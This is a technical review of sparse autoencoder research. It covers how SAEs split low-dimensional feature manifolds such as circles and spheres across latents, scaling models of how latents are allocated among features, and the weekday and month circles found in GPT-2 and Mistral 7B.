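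An encoder that subtracts nothing avoids this problem, because all its activations double when the input doubles. But each latent then fires on half of the circle, and in that arrangement extra atoms do not reduce the L1 penalty. The same holds in higher dimensions for atoms that come in opposite pairs and are spread evenly over the sphere, because their average L1 penalty equals that of the signed basis. The loss should therefore level off at two latents per dimension, as it did. Three atoms can also reconstruct a circle exactly, but only with activations that this kind of encoder cannot compute.

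The obstacle is the encoder. With the ideal activations that Dalili and Mahdavi assume, extra atoms would lower the L1 penalty at every radius, because the reduction is proportional to the length of the vector.

Thresholds cause the same difficulty in a JumpReLU SAE, for separate points as well as continuous circles. Suppose seven weekdays lie at equal angles in a plane and a Tuesday latent reads only that plane. A Monday input activates it 62 per cent as strongly as a Tuesday input of the same length. If lengths range from 0.5 to 2, the strongest Monday reaches 1.25 and the weakest Tuesday only 0.5, so no threshold can pass every Tuesday and block every Monday. A threshold can separate the two days only if lengths vary by less than a factor of about 1.6. Bhalla and colleagues found latents in Llama that respond selectively to particular days, so either the lengths there vary less than this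 or the days also differ in directions outside the plane.

TopK SAEs should not have this problem, because they rank latents against one another, and making an input stronger doesn't change the ranking if the encoder has no offsets. A TopK SAE can therefore give each arc of a circle its own latents at every intensity. Michaud and colleagues' result covers ReLU and JumpReLU, and there is no strong reason to expect it to hold for TopK.

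They also caution that a low-dimensional manifold may ripple through many other dimensions, as Olah had suggested, and that SAEs might then find quite different solutions. They leave open whether SAEs trained on language models behave like those in either experiment.

### Forty-eight manifolds in one space

Bhalla and colleagues built a more crowded test with 48 manifolds, made up of six variants each of eight types of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat disks and line segments. The helices, for example, differed in pitch. They centred every manifold on zero, rescaled it to the same average size, and placed it in a randomly chosen subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each input was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained nine TopK SAEs on two million inputs, each with 512 latents and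 a different value of $k$ from 3 to 25, and evaluated them on a further million.

To score capture, they defined the restricted $R^2$, which measures how much of one manifold a few latents can reconstruct. It takes all the inputs that contain the manifold and compares the manifold's true contribution to each input, $m_j$, with the part that comes from $n$ chosen latents, $\hat{m}_j^{(n)}$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \|m_j - \hat{m}_j^{(n)}\|^2}{\sum_j \|m_j - \bar{m}\|^2}$$

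Here $\bar{m}$ is the average of the true contributions. The procedure picks the $n$ latents one at a time, each time taking the decoder direction that explains the most of what remains of the manifold and then removing everything along that direction. The score uses the activations the SAE produced on the full mixture, so it also drops when the encoder fails to activate the right latents. A score near 1 when $n$ equals the dimension of the manifold's subspace indicates capture. Bhalla and colleagues calculated the score for values of $n$ from two below that dimension to two above.

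Two other measures describe the latents. Support size is the number of latents that fire on at least 10 per cent of a manifold's points. Receptive field spread measures how far apart the points that activate a typical latent are. It ranges from 0 for a tight patch to 1 for the whole manifold.

Bhalla and colleagues describe three regimes as $k$ rises, which they call shattering, capture and dilution. In shattering, at the lowest $k$, the SAE has too few active latents for all the manifolds in an input. Each latent responds to several manifolds, and each manifold is split across unrelated sets of latents. This differs from the arrangement in which each latent covers its own stretch of one manifold. In capture, at intermediate $k$, a compact set of latents spans each manifold's subspace. In dilution, at high $k$, many redundant latents fire on every point and each becomes less specific. The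 restricted $R^2$ peaks near $k=4$, the number of manifolds in each input.

A peak at $k=4$ is surprisingly low. The eight manifold types span 21 dimensions in total, or about 2.6 each, so reconstructing four active manifolds exactly in a basis requires about 10.5 active latents on average. With $k=4$, there is only one active latent per manifold, and one latent at a time cannot trace a circle accurately. The evidence for a drop below 4 also comes from a single setting, $k=3$.

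Another measurement from the same benchmark agrees better with the arithmetic. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which latents fire together, and the groups it recovered matched the planted manifolds most closely at $k$ of about 8 to 16.

How the restricted $R^2$ chooses latents could account for some of the disagreement. Suppose an SAE represents a circle perfectly with a signed basis of four latents. The procedure first picks the latent for one direction, say east, and removes everything along the east–west axis. The west latent now appears to explain nothing, so the procedure picks north or south next. East and north, for example, reconstruct a quarter of the circle exactly and miss the opposite quarter entirely, which gives a restricted $R^2$ of 0.5. Nothing then remains to explain, so any further picks are nearly arbitrary. Signed bases in higher dimensions score about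 0.5 for the same reason. A low restricted $R^2$ therefore doesn't rule out a compact basis, and the score could fall at the very budgets that first allow signed bases.

Support size can also be misleading when a circle is finely shattered. If 24 latents divided the circle into equal arcs and one fired at a time, each would fire on about 4 per cent of the points, which is too few to count, so the support would appear small.

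The benchmark is also less crowded than it looks. Its subspaces total 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space, so they could almost all have been perpendicular, although random placement makes them overlap somewhat. Signed bases for all 48 manifolds would take 252 latents, about half of the dictionary. At $k=25$, TopK activates more than twice as many latents as the four active manifolds need, and training included a term that revives latents that never fire. Some redundancy at high $k$ follows directly from these choices.

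### Subspaces under a tighter budget

Dalili and Mahdavi planted 256 features in a 768-dimensional space, each a subspace of 1 to 16 dimensions. They made each input from four of these features plus a little noise. All features were equally common and had the same average squared length. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents on about 12 million inputs, with an L0 of 64 in one condition and 32 in the other.

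To measure splitting, they projected each latent's contribution onto a feature's subspace and counted how many latents made up 90 per cent of the total squared length of these projections. They also recorded how much of the variance in the subspace the SAE explained.

| Dimension of feature | Latents, L0 = 64 | Latents, L0 = 32 | Variance explained, L0 = 64 | Variance explained, L0 = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
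| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 | 92.6% | 47.1% |

The number of latents for the 16-dimensional features jumps from 31.8 to 646.8 when L0 falls from 64 to 32, but every other entry in the table is close to two latents per dimension. The loss levelled off at the same ratio in Michaud and colleagues' experiments. These counts are consistent with TopK SAEs learning a signed basis for nearly every feature. In this report's terminology that is still mild fragmentation, since four latents exceed the two dimensions of a plane, but a set of 32 latents for a 16-dimensional feature is far from a tiling.

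The L0 budget explains where the collapse happens. In a signed basis, a feature needs one active latent per dimension. The worst case is four 16-dimensional features, which need 64 latents, so an L0 of 64 is always enough. If the features are divided evenly among the five sizes in the table, an average input needs about 33, slightly more than the smaller budget allows. With TopK, this shortage affects the largest features first, because one active latent explains about a quarter of a four-dimensional feature's squared length but only a sixteenth of a 16-dimensional one's.

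Dalili and Mahdavi point out that reconstruction of these features falls from 92.6 to 47.1 per cent at the same time, so the 647 latents do not tile them finely and faithfully. Most of these latents must also contribute to several features, because the dictionary has only 4,096. Even if only 16 of the 256 features had 16 dimensions, separate sets of 647 would take more than 10,000 latents.

Part of the count may come from overlap between features. A random 16-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space contains about 2 per cent of the squared length of any unrelated vector, so the other three features in an input add about 6 per cent of one feature's squared length to its subspace. When the SAE reconstructs the feature well, this overlap fits within the 10 per cent that the count excludes. When more than half of the feature is missing, the overlap makes up about 12 per cent of what remains,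 and the count begins to include latents that represent other features. Reconstruction quality does collapse, but 646.8 probably overstates how many latents represent the feature.

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) reports a less encouraging result from a simpler test of linear subspaces, in which a TopK SAE was trained on 500,000 points assigned at random to three four-dimensional subspaces of a 40-dimensional space. Even with $k=4$, the dimension of each subspace, the SAE had no consistent set of active latents for any of them. This rules out capture by four fixed latents, but it doesn't show that the SAE tiled the subspaces. If the SAE's activations could not be negative, a signed basis would give the same result, because it would have eight latents per subspace and the signs of the input's coordinates would determine which four were active.

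### What decides between a basis and a tiling

The result of a second experiment by Dalili and Mahdavi seems to contradict that of their first. They placed a circle, a sphere and a helix in a 64-dimensional space with 5 per cent noise and trained ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with 256 latents. In all three SAEs, each latent fired over only a limited stretch of the circle or helix. The TopK and BatchTopK SAEs kept four latents active per input, more than the two or three dimensions of the shapes, so the covering bound did not require them to split anything.

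| Planted data | Experiment | Sparsity rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, fixed radius, 2 latents | Engels and colleagues | ReLU with L1 | Capture, using the bias |
| Circle, fixed radius, 10 latents | Engels and colleagues | ReLU with L1 | Tiling |
| Spheres, fixed radius | Michaud and colleagues | ReLU with L1 | Tiling, by over 10,000 latents in high dimensions |
| Spheres, radius from 0.5 to 2 | Michaud and colleagues | ReLU with L1, JumpReLU | About two latents per dimension |
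| Circle, sphere and helix, 256 latents | Dalili and Mahdavi | ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK | Tiling |
| 256 subspaces, four per input | Dalili and Mahdavi | TopK, L0 = 64 | About two latents per dimension |
| 256 subspaces, four per input | Dalili and Mahdavi | TopK, L0 = 32 | The same up to 12 dimensions, collapse at 16 |
| 48 manifolds, four per input | Bhalla and colleagues | TopK, $k$ from 3 to 25 | Most compact near $k=4$, dilution at high $k$ |

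TopK may have tiled the simple shapes but found bases for the planted subspaces because only the first experiment had spare latents. The three small shapes need only a small part of a 256-latent dictionary. Signed bases for the 256 subspaces would take about 4,200 latents if the features are divided evenly among the five sizes, slightly more than the 4,096 available. The TopK loss doesn't penalise redundant latents, and once enough latents can be active for an exact reconstruction, it doesn't favour a basis over many directions in the same plane. If the dictionary has many such directions, the four largest activations belong to the four latents closest to the input, so the responses are localised. This explanation fits both results, but Dalili and Mahdavi also changed the shapes, the noise and the number of active features between the two experiments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the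 effect of dictionary size.

An L1 penalty rewards an SAE for tiling a feature with many latents, at least when the feature's intensity (its radius) is fixed. Michaud and colleagues made the cleanest comparison in this group of experiments, because they changed only whether the radius was fixed or varied. The range of radii determined whether ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs tiled the feature, even with thousands of spare latents.

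A TopK SAE with too few active latents represents the largest features badly and scatters what is left of them over shared latents. With too many, it has to activate latents that the input does not need. The best number differs between experiments. By Dalili and Mahdavi's counts, it is near one active latent per dimension present in the input. By Bhalla and colleagues' restricted $R^2$, it is near one per manifold, but by their recovered groups it is closer to one per dimension.

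Dimension seems to matter mainly because it increases how much tiling reduces the L1 penalty and how many active latents a basis needs under TopK. But dimension alone does not determine whether an SAE tiles a feature or learns a basis for it. Michaud and colleagues' SAEs tiled a two-dimensional circle of fixed radius, while TopK SAEs gave 12-dimensional subspaces about two latents per dimension at both budgets.

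If the argument about thresholds is right, TopK SAEs with spare latents should tile a circle whatever its range of intensities. Bhalla and colleagues' benchmark could be used to test this. Its flat disks fill a plane from the centre outwards, so their points vary in length, while its circles have a fixed radius in a plane of the same size. If varying intensity favours a basis under TopK as well, the disks should use fewer latents than the circles at the same $k$.

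## How many latents one common manifold can take up

An SAE trained on a language model has a fixed number of latents to divide among all the features in the model's activations. If using more latents to tile a common sphere keeps lowering the loss, those latents are unavailable for rarer features, which the SAE may then miss altogether. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* treats this as a problem of allocating latents to minimize the loss.

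The model comes from research on why neural networks improve predictably as they grow. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, described a dataset as a collection of clusters whose sizes follow a power law, and a network as having a fixed capacity to divide among them. Adding capacity to a cluster lowers the error there, but each addition helps less than the last. The best strategy is to add capacity to the largest cluster until adding it to the next-largest would reduce the total error more, and so on down the list. Brill tested this on 316 simulated clusters with a form of nearest-neighbour regression, trying 2,000 random ways to divide 500 units of capacity. The best of these agreed with the predicted division. Michaud and colleagues replaced clusters with features and capacity with latents.

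### From one loss to a sum over features

Let $p_i$ be the fraction of inputs that contain feature $i$, $n_i$ the number of latents the SAE gives it, and $L_i(n_i)$ the lowest average loss those latents can achieve on the feature, counting both reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. Training then amounts to choosing the $n_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

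This form assumes that each latent fires only when one particular feature is present, that its decoder direction lies inside that feature's subspace, and that the subspaces of different features are exactly perpendicular. If every latent belongs to one feature, the sparsity penalty on an input is the sum of the penalties for the features present. If the errors on different features are also perpendicular, then by Pythagoras's theorem the squared length of the total error is the sum of their squared lengths.

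Real data violate all three assumptions. Feature absorption breaks the one about decoder directions, because the latent for "short" takes on part of the "starts with S" direction. In the planted benchmark of Bhalla and colleagues, single latents responded to several manifolds when $k$ was low. Superposition rules out exactly perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues note that absorption and overlapping features are violations, and accept them for convenience.

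The model also assumes that training finds the best allocation, but Plascencia (2026) gives a reason to doubt this in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*. In 200 training runs on synthetic features, the SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full set of true features. The learned directions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the true ones, and about ten times too many latents were active. Plascencia concludes that trained SAEs need not reach the minimum of their objective. The runs covered only ten of the 165 planned settings, so the result may not be general, but it suggests that the allocation model may not describe what gradient descent does.

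### One latent per feature

In the simplest case, there are no manifolds, and every feature is a single direction that is either present at strength 1 or absent. Without a latent, feature $i$ adds 1 to the loss whenever it appears. One latent reconstructs it perfectly and leaves only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$, so adding that latent reduces the expected loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the feature appears. A second latent would not reduce the loss any further.

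The best allocation therefore gives one latent to each of the $N$ most common features, so doubling the dictionary doubles the number of features found. Consistent with this, Anthropic researchers found earlier that SAEs learn features for concepts roughly in order of how often the concepts occur. If frequencies follow a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, where $i$ is a feature's rank, the loss that more latents could still remove shrinks as $N^{-\alpha}$.

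### When every feature can absorb more latents

Suppose every feature is a manifold whose loss keeps falling as the SAE tiles it with more latents, so that $L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$ for $n$ latents. If $\beta$ is small, each extra latent reduces the loss only a little, but that reduction shrinks slowly as more latents are added.

Adding a latent to a feature that already has $n$ of them lowers the total loss by an amount proportional to $p_i\, n^{-(1+\beta)}$. At the best allocation this gain is the same for every feature, because otherwise the SAE could lower its loss by moving a latent from one feature to another. Setting the gains equal gives

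$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

The rule runs down to the rank $D$ at which a feature would receive a single latent. Rarer features get none, so $D$ is the number of features the SAE finds. Since $n_D = 1$, feature $i$ gets $(D/i)^\gamma$ latents, and the total is

$$N \approx D^\gamma \sum_{i=1}^{D} i^{-\gamma}$$

If $\alpha < \beta$, then $\gamma < 1$ and the sum grows roughly as $D^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$. The powers of $D$ combine to give $D \approx (1-\gamma)N$, so the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size. The total loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, as it does without manifolds.

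If $\beta < \alpha$, then $\gamma$ is above 1 and the sum approaches a fixed number however many terms it has. In that case $N \propto D^\gamma$, which gives

$$D \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

Because the exponent is less than 1, the SAE finds fewer features per latent as it grows. The total loss now falls as $N^{-\beta}$. Michaud and colleagues call this regime pathological. It arises when the value of a new feature falls faster with the feature's rank than the value of another tile falls with the number of tiles, so most extra latents go to features the SAE has already found.

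To see how far apart the regimes are, we can set $\alpha = 0.5$ and compare $\beta = 1$, an easy case chosen arbitrarily, with $\beta = 0.05$, the slope that Michaud and colleagues measured for fixed-radius spheres of dimension 6 to 8.

| Latents | Found, one latent per feature | Found, $\beta = 1$ | Found, $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 260,000 | 7,500 |
| 100 million | 100 million | 25 million | 188,000 |

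With a million latents and $\beta = 1$, the most common feature takes about 11,500 of them, or just over 1 per cent. With $\beta = 0.05$ it takes about 346,000, and the ten most common features together take 72 per cent of the latents. This tiling reduces the SAE's loss only a little, because at this $\beta$ the loss falls very slowly as a feature takes more latents.

### One manifold among ordinary features

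It is unlikely that every feature in a language model is a high-dimensional manifold, so Michaud and colleagues simulated a milder case. Only the most common feature was a manifold with power-law loss, and all the others needed exactly one latent. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and made $\beta$ much smaller. With 100 million latents, the simulated SAE found about 3 million features, and the single manifold took the other 97 million latents.

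The marginal argument gives the same figure. The SAE should keep adding latents to the manifold as long as the next one gains more than a latent for the most common undiscovered feature would. With $\beta = 0.05$, the two gains are equal at about 2.9 million features. By the same calculation, the manifold would take up more than two-thirds of even a 16,384-latent dictionary.

The result is sensitive to the manifold's loss curve. In the simulation, a manifold with one latent adds as much loss as an undiscovered ordinary feature. A real SAE might remove most of that loss with its first few latents and gain little by tiling. If the manifold's loss were a quarter as large at every width, the SAE would find about 7 million features instead of 3 million, which is still a small fraction of 100 million. But if the loss levelled off at two latents per dimension, as it did for planted spheres of varying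 intensity, the SAE could use almost the whole dictionary for other features.

### Firing frequencies in Gemma Scope

Whether real SAEs are in the pathological regime depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and nobody has measured either directly. To estimate $\alpha$, Michaud and colleagues used Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. They ranked the latents by how often they fire and measured how quickly the frequency drops between the 100th and the 10,000th latent. On logarithmic axes, the slope was $-0.74$ for an SAE with 16,000 latents and $-0.57$ for one with 32,000. They write that these slopes would imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matched one feature.

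That reading doesn't fit the paper's definition of $\alpha$. In the model, frequency falls with rank as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so the log-log slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, and the measured slopes give $\alpha$ values of about $-0.26$ and $-0.43$. But the model assumes that $\alpha$ is positive. Taken at face value, a negative $\alpha$ would be evidence against the pathological regime, because frequencies would fall so slowly that the next feature would always be nearly as common as the last.

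But tiling flattens the curve of latent firing rates, because it replaces one frequent feature with many latents that each fire less often. In the allocation model, if every point on a manifold activates about the same number of latents, each latent for feature $i$ fires at a rate proportional to $p_i/n_i$, which under the best allocation is proportional to $n_i^\beta$. With 16,384 latents, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, firing rates would differ by a factor of only about 1.5 across the whole dictionary. The Gemma Scope slopes correspond to a factor of 14 to 30 between the 100th and 10,000th latents. This is some evidence against a dictionary in which every feature is heavily tiled, though it can't exclude a few large manifolds among ordinary features.

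Michaud and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate $\alpha$, which they call highly speculative. If an SAE's features are the units from which the language model builds its abilities, how fast language models improve with size should reflect how common those units are. The published exponents for that improvement, 0.07 and 0.34, are both above 0.05, so on this estimate the fixed-radius spheres of dimension 6 to 8 would cause pathological scaling.

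### Nearest neighbours among decoder directions

When many latents tile the same low-dimensional manifold, neighbouring latents must point in nearly the same direction, so the cosine similarity between each decoder direction and its nearest neighbour should be close to 1.

Michaud and colleagues computed these cosines for Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The cosines were well above those of random directions, but few latents had a near-duplicate. In some of the SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. The researchers examined these latents in one SAE of about 262,000 latents and found that every such neighbour was dead, meaning it did not fire once in over 250 million tokens. So these pairs were not dividing up a manifold.

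The live members of the pairs were unusual, and many fired on single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues cannot explain this but wonder whether the SAE began to tile some manifold of characters during training and then, to reduce L0, shut down one latent of each pair when the two came too close. They did not test this idea.

The results were different for Inception-v1, an older image-recognition network. In an L1 SAE with 7,680 latents trained on one of its layers, a meaningful fraction of the latents had a very high cosine similarity with their nearest neighbour. Tiling could produce this, but so could duplication. Two identical latents whose activations sum to 1 incur the same L1 penalty as a single latent with an activation of 1, so an L1 penalty does little to discourage copies. An L0 penalty does discourage them. The contrast with Gemma Scope may therefore come from the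 training rule rather than from how images and text are represented. Comparing which inputs activate each latent would help separate the two explanations, since exact copies can fire on the same inputs while tiles respond to neighbouring stretches of the manifold.

The cosine test also misses much fragmentation. Seven evenly spaced weekday latents would have nearest-neighbour cosines of about 0.62, and twelve month latents about 0.87. A circle needs 26 evenly spaced latents before neighbours pass 0.97. High-dimensional manifolds, which can take up the most latents, are even harder to detect. If 10,000 latents pointed in random directions within an eight-dimensional subspace, the typical nearest-neighbour cosine would be about 0.94, and even spacing would make it lower. The Gemma Scope result is good evidence against thousands of latents crowded onto a circle, but weak evidence about spheres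 of dimension 6 to 8.

### The loss curves of real dictionaries

Michaud and colleagues say they do not resolve whether SAEs scale pathologically in practice, because they don't know the true distribution of feature frequencies or the geometry of real manifolds. They see their contribution as framing the problem.

A later study, *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026), bears on this indirectly. It used 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B to estimate, for each layer, the exponent with which reconstruction loss falls as the dictionary widens. About five-sixths of the way through each model, the exponent was within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that Gao and colleagues measured at the same relative depth in GPT-4. In the allocation model, the loss exponent equals the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so a value near 0.18 would mean that both are at least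 about 0.18 at that depth, well above the 0.05 of the fixed-radius spheres.

The exponent varied with the geometry of each layer's activations. In the 9B model, a measure of curvature explained 93 per cent of the variation between layers, and intrinsic dimension (the number of independent directions in which the activations vary locally) explained 81 per cent. To separate the two effects, Zaher and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 256 to 4,096 latents on 150 synthetic manifolds of dimension 4 to 16. For manifolds of dimension 7 and above, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82 per cent of the variation in how fast the loss fell, and curvature only 9 per cent. Curvature mattered more for the error that remained at the largest width.

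The allocation model predicts a link between geometry and the loss exponent when $\beta$ is the smaller number, which is the pathological case. But Zaher and colleagues measured the geometry of all the activations at a layer together, which depends on both the shape of each feature and how many are active at once. Most layers also had SAEs of only two widths in common, and the wider ones had different training budgets. Above all, they measured loss, and a loss exponent of 0.18 could come from either regime. Telling the regimes apart would require counting the latents on particular manifolds as the dictionary grows.

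## Weekday, month and year circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Researchers need to know which manifolds a language model contains before they can count the latents on them, and Engels and colleagues supplied the standard examples. They searched SAEs trained on GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension, and in both models they found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. They looked for clusters of latents with similar directions, because if an SAE spreads a circle over many such latents, those latents should form a cluster that reconstructs the circle.

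### When a feature counts as irreducible

The search needs a rule that excludes pairs of unrelated latents, which would otherwise count as two-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split them into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet at least one of two conditions.

A feature is separable if it can be split into two statistically independent parts, $a$ and $b$, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. For example, the latitude and longitude of a place always occur together, but they are two features if knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

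A feature is a mixture if part of its distribution lies in fewer dimensions than the rest and does not overlap with it:

$$p(a,b) = w\,p(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p(a,b)$$

The term $\delta(b)$ represents the inputs on which $b$ is exactly zero, and $w$ is their share of all inputs. Dog breeds could work this way, with one axis for each breed and every axis except the poodle axis at zero when the text mentions a poodle. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

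Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced each one with a score. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts, over all rotations:

$$S(f) = \min I(a;b)$$

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. The index is zero for a round Gaussian cloud. It is high for a circle because, at any rotation of the axes, knowing the horizontal coordinate leaves only two possible values for the vertical one. The index was computed by trying 1,000 angles and estimating the mutual information on a 40 by 40 grid.

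The $\epsilon$-mixture index looks for a straight band across the points that catches as many of them as possible:

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{E[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

The vector $v$ and the offset $c$ set the band's direction and position, and with $\epsilon = 0.1$ it extends on each side by a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from its centre line. If the points for poodles lie on one axis of a plane and an equal number for beagles lie on the other, a band along the poodle axis contains at least half of the points, so the index is at least 0.5. For points spread evenly around a circle, the band containing the most points lies just inside the rim and contains about 22 per cent of them. An irreducible feature should therefore have a high $S$ and a low $M$.

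The weekday cluster in GPT-2 has an $S$ of 0.95 bits and an $M$ of 0.475 in the plane that shows the circle. These values fall between those of two synthetic features from Engels and colleagues, one built to be irreducible (2.68 bits and 0.18) and one reducible (0.37 bits and 0.64). The argument that the weekday feature is irreducible depends on comparing it with other clusters from the same SAE, most of which score worse on both indices.

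The indices also don't distinguish a continuous ring from separate points. Under the strict definition, seven exact points are a mixture, because a line through Monday alone contains a seventh of the inputs. But if the points are equally common and evenly spaced around a circle, $M$ is only 2/7 (about 0.29) and $S$ is about 1.95 bits, and both values suggest an irreducible feature. A good score therefore doesn't show that the model uses the arc between Monday and Tuesday.

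### Rebuilding activations from one cluster

Engels and colleagues expect such a cluster because a sparsity penalty favours spanning a plane with many latents rather than two. If only two latents span the plane, both have to fire, because inputs that activate only one would lie on a line and the feature would be a mixture, not irreducible. When many latents span the plane, neighbouring ones have directions with high cosine similarity.

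On a circle, an L1 penalty only weakly favors describing each day with a single latent. The SAEs that Engels and colleagues trained on Mistral favored this more strongly because they used an $L_p$ penalty with $p = 1/2$, which in effect adds up the square roots of the activations. This penalty is 1 for one latent with an activation of 1, and 1.41 for two latents with activations of 0.5. An L1 penalty would be 1 in both cases.

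For GPT-2 small, they used an existing SAE with about 25,000 latents at layer 7 and proceeded as follows.

1. Compute the angle between every pair of decoder directions.
2. Sort the latents into 1,000 clusters with spectral clustering, a standard method that uses these similarities to find groups of latents with closely related directions.
3. Choose a cluster, run the SAE on text, and set every latent outside the cluster to zero. Rebuild each activation vector from the latents that remain, skipping tokens on which none of them fires.
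4. Find the principal components of the rebuilt vectors, which are the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. Project the vectors onto the planes formed by components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5.
5. Compute both indices in each plane, average them, and rank the clusters by $S$ multiplied by $1 - M$.

Step 3 strips away everything else that the token's activation vector contains, which would otherwise swamp a small circle.

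Spectral clustering was too slow for the 65,536 latents of the Mistral SAE at layer 8, so Engels and colleagues linked each latent to its two most similar neighbours, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. Changing the number of neighbours made little difference to the weekday cluster. The cut-off mattered more, because a low one merged everything into one cluster and a high one left every latent unconnected. The weekday cluster still appeared over a fair range in between. Later methods compare latents by other measures, such as how often they fire together.

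A cut-off of 0.5 does little to ensure that clusters separated in this way span nearly orthogonal subspaces, as they should in theory. Two planes can share a direction even when no basis vector of one has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any basis vector of the other.

The method also misses a circle unless the SAE has split it finely enough. Seven evenly spaced directions in a plane are close enough to be linked, but the cosine between neighbours falls to 0.31 with five directions and to zero with four. The search would therefore miss a circle if the SAE had learned a compact signed basis for it.

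### The circles and the cone

Engels and colleagues inspected about 500 of the GPT-2 clusters by hand and picked out three, in which the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century each lie in order around a circle. The three clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. Because they had already been chosen by eye, their ranks are a better test of the indices than of the discovery. When the researchers instead ranked each cluster by the better of its positions on the two indices, the days and years moved only slightly, to 8th and 12th, but the months fell to 105th.

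The circles mostly appear in the second and third principal components. The first component is an intensity axis, which corresponds to the circle's radius, so Engels and colleagues suggest that the whole shape is best seen as a cone. Weekdays with weak intensity lie near the tip, and those with strong intensity lie near the rim. This fits Olah's description of a circle as a family of rays from zero.

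A cone makes capture easier in one respect, because the intensity axis gives every day a shared positive component that replaces the offset a flat circle needs. Three latents whose directions enclose the cone can then reconstruct every point on it with non-negative activations. This solution still has a higher L1 penalty than tiling. If the sides of the cone lie 45 degrees from its axis, the three activations add up to about 1.58 for a vector of length one, while the sum for a finely tiled cone approaches 1. Once intensity is included, the feature's subspace has three dimensions, so three latents would be the right number for capturing it.

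In Mistral, the search produced about 2,700 clusters, and Engels and colleagues inspected roughly 2,000 of them. They found the day and month circles again, with some extra points. "Weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. They found no other cluster in Mistral that was both clearly irreducible and obviously interesting.

The search's low yield worried the researchers, who could not tell which of several explanations was right. They may have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, most multidimensional features may have more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may be few such features to find. The design of the search makes the first three plausible, because people easily recognise circles in a flat plot but can overlook a surface that curls through five dimensions, and the indices examine only one plane at a time.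 Some GPT-2 clusters did show other kinds of structure. In two of the highest-ranked, for the tokens "such" and "B", the positions of the points seemed to depend partly on which token came next.

### Order and the superposition hypothesis

The weekday directions are in calendar order, which is a problem for the superposition hypothesis in its original form. Under that hypothesis, one could fully describe an activation space by listing the features, saying when each is active, and assigning them any set of nearly orthogonal directions. A direction's placement would matter only through the interference it causes. A label such as "fires on Tuesday" does not record the calendar order. Mere similarity among the seven directions would be less surprising, since weekdays occur in similar sentences.

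The full table of cosines between the latents' directions determines how those directions are arranged, up to a rotation. For 25,000 latents, the table has over 300 million entries. Like the model's weights, it would contain the weekday circle without explaining it.

In the broader model that Engels and colleagues proposed, the order of the days belongs to the coordinates inside one feature, and only the placement of whole subspaces is left to near-orthogonality. They point out that this is a stricter hypothesis than the original, because any multidimensional feature can also be written as a sum of one-dimensional pieces. They also show that it leaves plenty of room. In a space of dimension $d$, the number of features that fit, each with up to $d_{max}$ dimensions, is at least

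$$\frac{1}{d_{max}}\, e^{C d \delta^2 / d_{max}^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted overlap and $C$ is a constant. The count still grows exponentially with $d$, but for planes the exponent is a quarter of what it is for lines. If the bound is close to the truth, a model has a strong reason to store each feature in as few dimensions as it can.

The share of an activation space that this repair accounts for depends on how common ordered shapes are. Two clear cases among 2,000 Mistral clusters suggest that they are rare, but a search that relies on features being finely split and visible in two-dimensional plots would undercount them.

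### Testing whether the models use the circles

To test whether a model uses the circles found in plots or only produces them as a by-product, Engels and colleagues wrote calendar arithmetic prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Seven days and seven durations give 49 weekday prompts, and twelve months and twelve durations give 144 month prompts.

| Model | Weekday prompts correct | Month prompts correct |
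|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

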